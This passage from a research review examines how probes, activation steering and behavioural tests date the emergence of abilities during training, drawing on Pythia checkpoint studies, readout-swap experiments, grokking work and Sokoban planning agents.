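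This rise could mean that the probe increasingly finds the right answer, or that the network increasingly responds to the push. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore ran the same kind of edit with the true answer as the target, and another along a random direction of the same length. They counted the repaired errors at three checkpoints:

| Model | Step | Errors | Repaired, true answer as target | Repaired, probe's answer as target | Repaired, random direction |
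|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

(These counts give slightly different rates from the shares quoted above.)

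At step 8,000, the smaller model already responds strongly to steering towards the true answer, so the weak result from steering towards the probe's answer must come largely from wrong targets. The two edits are identical when the probe is right, so their results can differ only where it is wrong. Steering towards the true answer repaired 183 more errors than steering towards the probe's answer. The probe was therefore wrong on at least 183 of the 298, or 61%. The exact share is unknown because the researchers did not save the probe's answer for each trial.

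The damage to correct answers supports the same explanation. At step 8,000, probe-guided steering changed the smaller model's accuracy over all 400 trials from 0.255 to 0.238. It repaired 56 errors, so it must also have spoiled about 63 of the 102 correct answers, assuming both figures describe the same run, as the number of errors suggests. The method edits a correct answer only when the probe disagrees with it, so the probe was wrong in those cases too. By the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753 and, by the same arithmetic, spoiled only about 2 of 129 correct answers.

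The choice of target therefore changes the date. If the threshold is a repair rate of 50%, steering Pythia-1.4B to the true answer passes it between steps 1,000 and 8,000, while steering to the probe's answer passes it only after step 8,000. For Pythia-6.9B, both pass it after step 8,000. Both repair rates also rise a good deal between that step and the end of training, so a better probe alone cannot explain the change in that model.

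In other models, steering is limited mainly by how weakly the network responds to it. In the earlier study, steering the fully trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to the true answer at the chosen layer repaired only 18% of its errors. A better probe could not have helped much there, because even a perfect probe would only have supplied the same target.

The low repair rate at step 1,000 doesn't prove that the network could not respond to steering. The researchers built *u* from the probe's weights even when they supplied the true answer, so a poor probe could have produced a poor direction. They also chose the layer separately at each checkpoint, which makes the early result harder to interpret.

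A high repair rate also doesn't prove that the network normally uses this direction. The edit is half as long as the activation vector and points towards a particular answer word. Later layers might turn the edit into that word even if they normally retrieve the answer another way. To check their code, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the last block's activations directly towards the output for the right word, which repaired 99 to 100% of errors. The Sokoban steering tests have the same limitation.

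### Onset, errors and refitted probes

Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the probe with the model's ordinary answers, using a second, separately coded implementation. They tested every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, with one fixed layer and the same trials for both measurements. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's accuracy reached only 0.610.

The probe and steering showed no detectable difference in onset. Steering lagged by an estimated 0.061 decades (interval −0.100 to 0.212), where a decade is a tenfold increase in training steps. That puts its onset at about 1.15 times the probe's step number, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.63 times. The probe was already above the 16.7% baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset could be earlier and the lag longer. The curves differed clearly in how far they rose, and the gap between them grew by 0.179 for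 each tenfold increase in steps.

Even when a probe is much more accurate than a model's answers, the model's scores for the possible answers may still reflect what the probe reads. Suppose a model always scores the first of two answers 0, and scores the second −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses the first answer, but its scores still show which one is right. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for this information in Pythia-1.4B's scores. At the end of training, a decoder trained on these scores did about as well on the model's errors as a decoder trained on the final activations. The right answer was the model's second choice in 43 of 193 errors, compared with 12 of 232 at step 1,000.

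Comparisons across checkpoints also depend on whether researchers refit the probe. The study followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model while reinforcement learning trained it to write code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's loss therefore came from a growing mismatch between the old probe and the new activations. The rest may mean that the information became harder to read with any linear probe, though these figures can't distinguish a rotation of the representation from a loss of information.

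A probe fitted to the finished network and applied to earlier checkpoints would therefore probably detect the information later than it first appeared, and steering with that probe could fail for the same reason. This does not explain Xun's results, because Xun trained a new probe at each checkpoint.

### Which difference explains the conflict

The two experiments have little in common beyond the Pythia models and the use of probes:

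| | Xun | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing an answer in controlled contrasts | Recalling one of several pairs from the prompt |
| Direction | One for each model, checkpoint and task family | Chosen separately for each trial |
| Length of the edit | 1 | Half the length of the activation vector |
| Trials edited | All | Only those where probe and model disagree |
| Measure | Average change in the answer score | Share of errors repaired |
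| Result late in training | No detectable effect | About two thirds of errors repaired in Pythia-1.4B |

Edit size is the most obvious candidate. Relative to the length of the activations, the second study's edit is about 80 times as large, based on the rough estimate for the 12B model. When Ravulapalli and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the edit strength on the finished Pythia-1.4B, the gain in accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.430 to 0.443 and 0.453. They report no strengths below 0.5, so we don't know how small an edit would still have worked. Small edits can matter in other settings. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), the largest push that kept Qwen2.5-7B within five points of its normal accuracy on a multiplication task was 1% of the activations' length.

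The choice of direction could matter as much as the size of the edit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* changed the direction of one activation vector, but kept its length, just before the model answered. With a direction built for each question, the mean accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%. Each of these directions came from states already known to produce the right answer to that question, so the 85% shows what a very good target can achieve. With one direction averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, although the edit was just as drastic. Xun's use of one direction for many items might therefore fail even with a larger edit.

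Some evidence also counts against a general split between reading and steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better for concepts whose activations are well separated by simple measures. Xun could not test this relationship because the probes scored close to 1 everywhere, leaving almost no variation to compare.

To decide between the explanations, researchers could run both tasks on the same Pythia-1.4B checkpoints. The model has a public checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000, as *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) notes, so they could examine the interval between steps 1,000 and 8,000 closely. They would vary:

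- the size of the edit, from 0.5% to 50% of the activations' length;
- the direction, either averaged over trials or chosen for each one, and built either from probe weights or from differences between average activations;
- the target, which could be the true answer, the probe's answer or a wrong answer.

If edit size explains the conflict, large edits should work on both tasks and small edits on neither. If the choice of direction explains it, averaged directions should fail on both tasks even at full strength. If edits work only on the recall task, whatever the setting, the difference lies in the tasks. Saving the probe's answer and the outcome for each trial would also show how often a repair failed because the target was wrong.

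This would still measure how the network responds to an artificial push. To test what it normally uses, researchers could take two prompts that have the same list of pairs but ask about different entities. They would replace only the part of the second prompt's activations that the probe reads with the same part from the first. If the model's answer changes to fit the first prompt's question, the model depends on that part at its natural size. The first checkpoint where this reliably happens would date causal use without requiring researchers to choose a steering strength.

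## When behaviour is the late marker

A probe can date an ability too early, but a behavioural test can also get the date wrong, because the network has to learn the readout that produces its words or moves. If earlier layers already compute something that the readout cannot yet express, the test dates the ability too late, to when the network learned to express it.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if its plans influence what it does. A plan that the readout doesn't use doesn't qualify, so the late date is correct by their definition. It is wrong only as a date for when the network began to form or compare plans.

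### One hidden state, two answers

In a language model, the readout is a matrix with one row of weights for each token (a word or part of a word). The logit of token *v* is the product of the last hidden state *h* and that token's row *w*ᵥ:

ℓᵥ = *h* · *w*ᵥ

Between two checkpoints, both can change:

Δℓᵥ = Δ*h* · *w*ᵥ + *h* · Δ*w*ᵥ + Δ*h* · Δ*w*ᵥ

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together. A curve of the model's answers mixes all three. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a readout swap to separate them, applying the readout from one checkpoint to the hidden state from another.

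One of their prompts is "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The model prefers "are" to "is" if *h* · (*w*ₐᵣₑ − *w*ᵢₛ) is positive. To take invented numbers, let *h* be (1, 3), where the second number marks the plural. If the difference between the two rows is (−1, 0.2) early in training and (−1, 0.8) later, the result rises from −0.4 to 1.4, so the same hidden state gives "is" at first and "are" later.

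At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout scored the right verb higher in 80.0% of 320 such prompts. The final readout, applied to the same hidden states, did so in 92.5%, a gain of 40 prompts. The model's answers therefore seem to understate what its hidden states contained.

But this gain is fragile. The coordinates of the hidden space can drift during training, so He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below what the model achieved with its own readout. A rotation preserves the lengths of the rows and the angles between them, so the final readout's advantage must depend on how its rows point relative to the early hidden states. The result of a swap can therefore depend on how the researcher aligns the two checkpoints.

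Still earlier in training, swapping in a readout from another checkpoint doesn't help. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects with 93% accuracy, but the model's own readout was at chance (50%), as was the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint (49%). Apparently the hidden states also had to change before any of these readouts could use the information. The model's own accuracy had risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lag between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

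Swapping in a later readout gives clearer evidence of a lag in ordinary next-token prediction. The step-1,000 readout lowered the prediction loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats and that of its step-512 states by 0.15, and a later readout still gave the early states their lowest loss after rotation. But the test text covered nine languages, and only 2.3% of the predictions were in English, compared with about 97% of the training data. On English alone, the best readout lowered the two losses by only 0.05 and 0.06 nats. The lag may be long mainly for tokens that the model rarely sees, since their readout rows get less training, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of differences in script.

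Some gaps between probe and behaviour remain at the end of training. For example, the verb after "The author that admires the senators" should be singular. In such sentences, a probe on the fully trained Pythia-6.9B recovers the subject's number perfectly, but the model ranks the correct verb higher in only 75% of them. A behavioural test with a threshold of 80% would therefore never give a date.

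### Changing how fast the readout learns

To test whether a slow readout delays behaviour, He and colleagues trained models of 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Three of the models differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate.

At each checkpoint, a probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, from common to rare. The researchers compared its accuracy with how often the model's own top prediction fell in the right class. They also broke the readout down into directions shared by groups of tokens and recorded when each was strongest.

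| Readout learning rate | Median step at which directions peak | Model catches up with probe by step | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | 1,024 | 3.369 |

The normal and fast runs have the same date because the checkpoints in this period, which double in step number (256, 512, 1,024 and so on), are too far apart to separate them. But at steps 256 and 512, the gap between probe and model was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one.

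This is stronger evidence than a comparison of curves from one run. When a probe's curve rises before a behavioural curve, the delay could come from the readout, from hidden states that are still improving or from a difference in how hard the two tests are. The training experiment changed the readout's learning rate and kept the architecture, data and starting weights the same, so the difference in timing must result from the learning rate, apart from random variation between runs. The behavioural date moved even though the models ended up about equally good, with final losses that differ by less than 0.04 nats.

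The intervention doesn't leave the hidden layers alone, however. If *p*ᵥ is the probability the model gives to token *v*, and *y*ᵥ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, the gradient that reaches the hidden state is

∂*L*/∂*h* = Σᵥ (*p*ᵥ − *y*ᵥ) *w*ᵥ

The hidden layers receive their gradients through the readout's weights, so raising the readout's learning rate also changes how those layers train. The experiment shows that this learning rate can shift when a behaviour appears, but not how much of the delay in Pythia's verb agreement comes from the readout. Each setting had only one run, and the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

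### Answers that a probe finds first

Billa found the same kind of gap on eight tasks: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. The models had six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. In the five sizes with probe results, a probe on the final hidden states was more accurate than the model's own answers on every task at the last checkpoint before the model learned the task.

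The probe is scored on each symbol, while the model is scored on the whole answer. In the smallest model, the probe reached 76% on multiplication and the model 44%. If errors in different digits are independent, the probe would get a three-digit answer right 0.76³ = 44% of the time, so the gap may come entirely from the scoring. Reversing five digits gives better evidence of a real gap. The 7.4-million-parameter model got no answers right, while the probe's 70% accuracy per symbol would give about 17% of whole answers right under the same assumption.

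Billa also reports a difference between hard and easy tasks, but it comes from a geometric measure called RankMe, not from the probes. RankMe estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use. With σ̄ᵢ as each singular value's share of their total,

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ σ̄ᵢ ln σ̄ᵢ)

On every task, this number fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication after the fall, often thousands of steps later. They learned the five easier tasks during the fall or soon after it, with no detectable gap in the larger models.

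The perfect record on hard tasks is less impressive than it looks, because almost any event in the first 1,000 steps will come before an ability that takes 3,000 steps to learn. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe on a logical deduction task reached its minimum at step 32, while accuracy was still zero at step 10,000 and reached 50% only at step 143,000. RankMe also did not predict the order in which the models would learn tasks of similar difficulty.

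A researcher can also get an earlier date without a probe, by measuring the output's log-probability instead of its accuracy. Log-probability passed its threshold 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy did, typically when accuracy was between 0 and 15%. But it is computed from the logits, so a slow readout delays it too.

### Decodable before any training

A probe may also give an early date for reasons unrelated to learning. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation vector, to its activations on one of them. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and also used a probe to try to identify the sentence from the activations at the position of the answer.

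After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the one in nine expected from guessing. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The probe was already right 37.2% of the time on the untrained network, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the early gap between probe and model may not reflect a very long readout lag.

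Even in an untrained network, attention layers mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. In a separate test, Rubin and colleagues altered a sentence in networks with random weights, without asking a question. When they used a vector eight times the typical length, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. The trace disappeared when they blocked attention between the altered sentence and later tokens.

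Training accounts for the rise from 37.2% to 98.3%, but a researcher using a 30% threshold would conclude that the ability emerged at step 0. The number comparisons in the study by He and colleagues, such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", have the same problem. A probe on the untrained Pythia-6.9B picks the right answer 86% of the time, probably because it learns a value for each number from the number's own token.

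The model's failure after 8.4 billion tokens may not be due to its readout either. The probe reads layer 24, and 39 more layers follow before the output. A model this early in training may also fail to understand the question. The result also depends on the setting, which the researchers chose after trying many. Altering the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the finished model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

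### What grokking waits for

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later. The delay is long enough for researchers to intervene on the hidden layers and the output stage separately.

Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. An encoder reads the digits of *n* in base 8, and a decoder writes the digits of the result. By step 2,000, a probe on the encoder told odd from even numbers with 99.7% accuracy, while the network got about 38% of answers right. Its accuracy didn't jump until around step 44,000. To find out which part was responsible, Gomezjurado combined trained and untrained parts:

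| Encoder | Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 70% at step 66,000, later 86.1% |
| Trained, frozen | New | 70% at step 24,000, later 92.4% |
| New | Trained, frozen | Declines during training |
| Trained, frozen | Reset to step 2,000 | 91.9% by step 22,000, later 97.6% |

Gomezjurado concludes that the encoder learns the structure early and the decoder is the bottleneck. But every frozen encoder in the table was fully trained, so a decoder would learn faster from it even if the encoder had been the bottleneck early in training.

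Training new decoders on frozen early encoders would be a more direct test. The parity probe cannot replace it, because the last digit of a base-8 number shows whether the number is odd or even. Probes for the remainders after division by 4, 8 and 16 also succeeded by about step 2,000, but these remainders depend only on the last two digits. To compute 3*n* + 1, the network has to carry across digits, and none of these probes tests whether the early encoder could support that.

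Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, intervened on the hidden representation instead. The task was to compute (*a* + *b*) mod 97, the remainder when the sum is divided by 97. An extra training term pulled the hidden states of examples in the same group together and pushed other examples apart. Only the grouping differed between conditions:

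| Examples in the same group share | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| The correct answer, (*a* + *b*) mod 97 | 22 of 30 |
| The difference, (*a* − *b*) mod 97 | 14 of 15 |
| A random label | 0 of 20 |
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |

The difference is the wrong answer to the task, but a network can represent it with the same periodic features of *a* and *b* that it can use for the sum. The network can only memorise a random grouping. Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network needs to form the right representation.

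The last row complicates this conclusion, since ordinary training succeeded every time. The extra term also made the network's weights grow, which can itself delay generalisation. When Howe used the correct grouping but matched the overall size of the weights to an ordinary run from the same starting point, all ten runs generalised, typically 6.6 times sooner. This is the best evidence that the representation was delaying generalisation. But it doesn't fully rule out the readout as the cause, because tight groups of hidden states are also easier to read.

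Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tracked the representation and the readout separately on modular addition and two other grokking tasks. The representation improved slowly and steadily before the jump in accuracy, while the readout quickly fitted the training examples. On this account, the readout learns too fast and settles on features that work only for examples it has seen. This is nearly the opposite of what He and colleagues found early in language-model training, so a late behavioural date doesn't by itself show which part of a network was late.

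### A policy head that lags behind a plan

In the Sokoban agent, the policy head, which is the part of the readout that scores possible moves, could lag behind a plan in the same way. The cell state would then contain a usable route before the head could turn it into good moves. The lag would probably be shorter than in a language model, because the agent has only five moves and practises scoring all of them at every step, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens, many of them rare.

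The training signal also limits how long a plan could exist before the policy head uses it. In a language model, many tokens depend on whether a noun is plural, so training can build up that feature before the rows for "is" and "are" use it well. The agent's training signal reaches the cell state only through the scores for its moves and the estimate of future reward, so training does not directly improve a plan that the policy head ignores unless the plan helps to estimate reward. In that case, the policy head might begin to use it later.

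A researcher could test this at an early checkpoint as follows:

1. Freeze the whole network except the policy head.
2. Replace the head with a new one and train it on reward until its play stops improving.
3. Compare how many new levels the agent solves with the old and new heads.
4. Remove the directions or channels that carry the plan, and check whether the new head loses its advantage.

Suppose the checkpoint solves 20% of levels with its own head and 50% with a newly trained one, but removing the plan brings the new head back down to 20%. The plan was good enough to improve play before the agent's own head could use it. If the new head does no better than the old one, either the delay is earlier in the network or there is no useful plan yet.

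The new head needs a control because it could learn to play without a plan. Even a linear head that scores five moves from the top layer has 10,240 weights. Training the same head on an untrained network would show how well it can play from a random encoding of the board.

Attaching the finished agent's head to the early network would be quicker because it needs no training. But the channels may have changed roles during training, so a failure would be hard to interpret. The drop to 56.6% after rotation in Pythia-1B is a reason to distrust even a successful swap until it holds up under several kinds of alignment.

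Either version could also miss a lag that arises just before the head, in the step that turns a plan into an action. A plan for a box gives the direction of a push, but the agent still has to work out which way to walk to get behind the box. In the finished agent, separate channels carry the next action. If an early network has the plan but not yet this step, a new linear head may be too simple to supply it. Also trying a small nonlinear head would help, although it could do more of the planning itself.

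Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues report this test for their Sokoban agents. The closest result here is from Gomezjurado's new decoders, but they learned from a fully trained encoder instead of an early one. They also have to write out a whole number digit by digit, while a policy head only scores a few moves.
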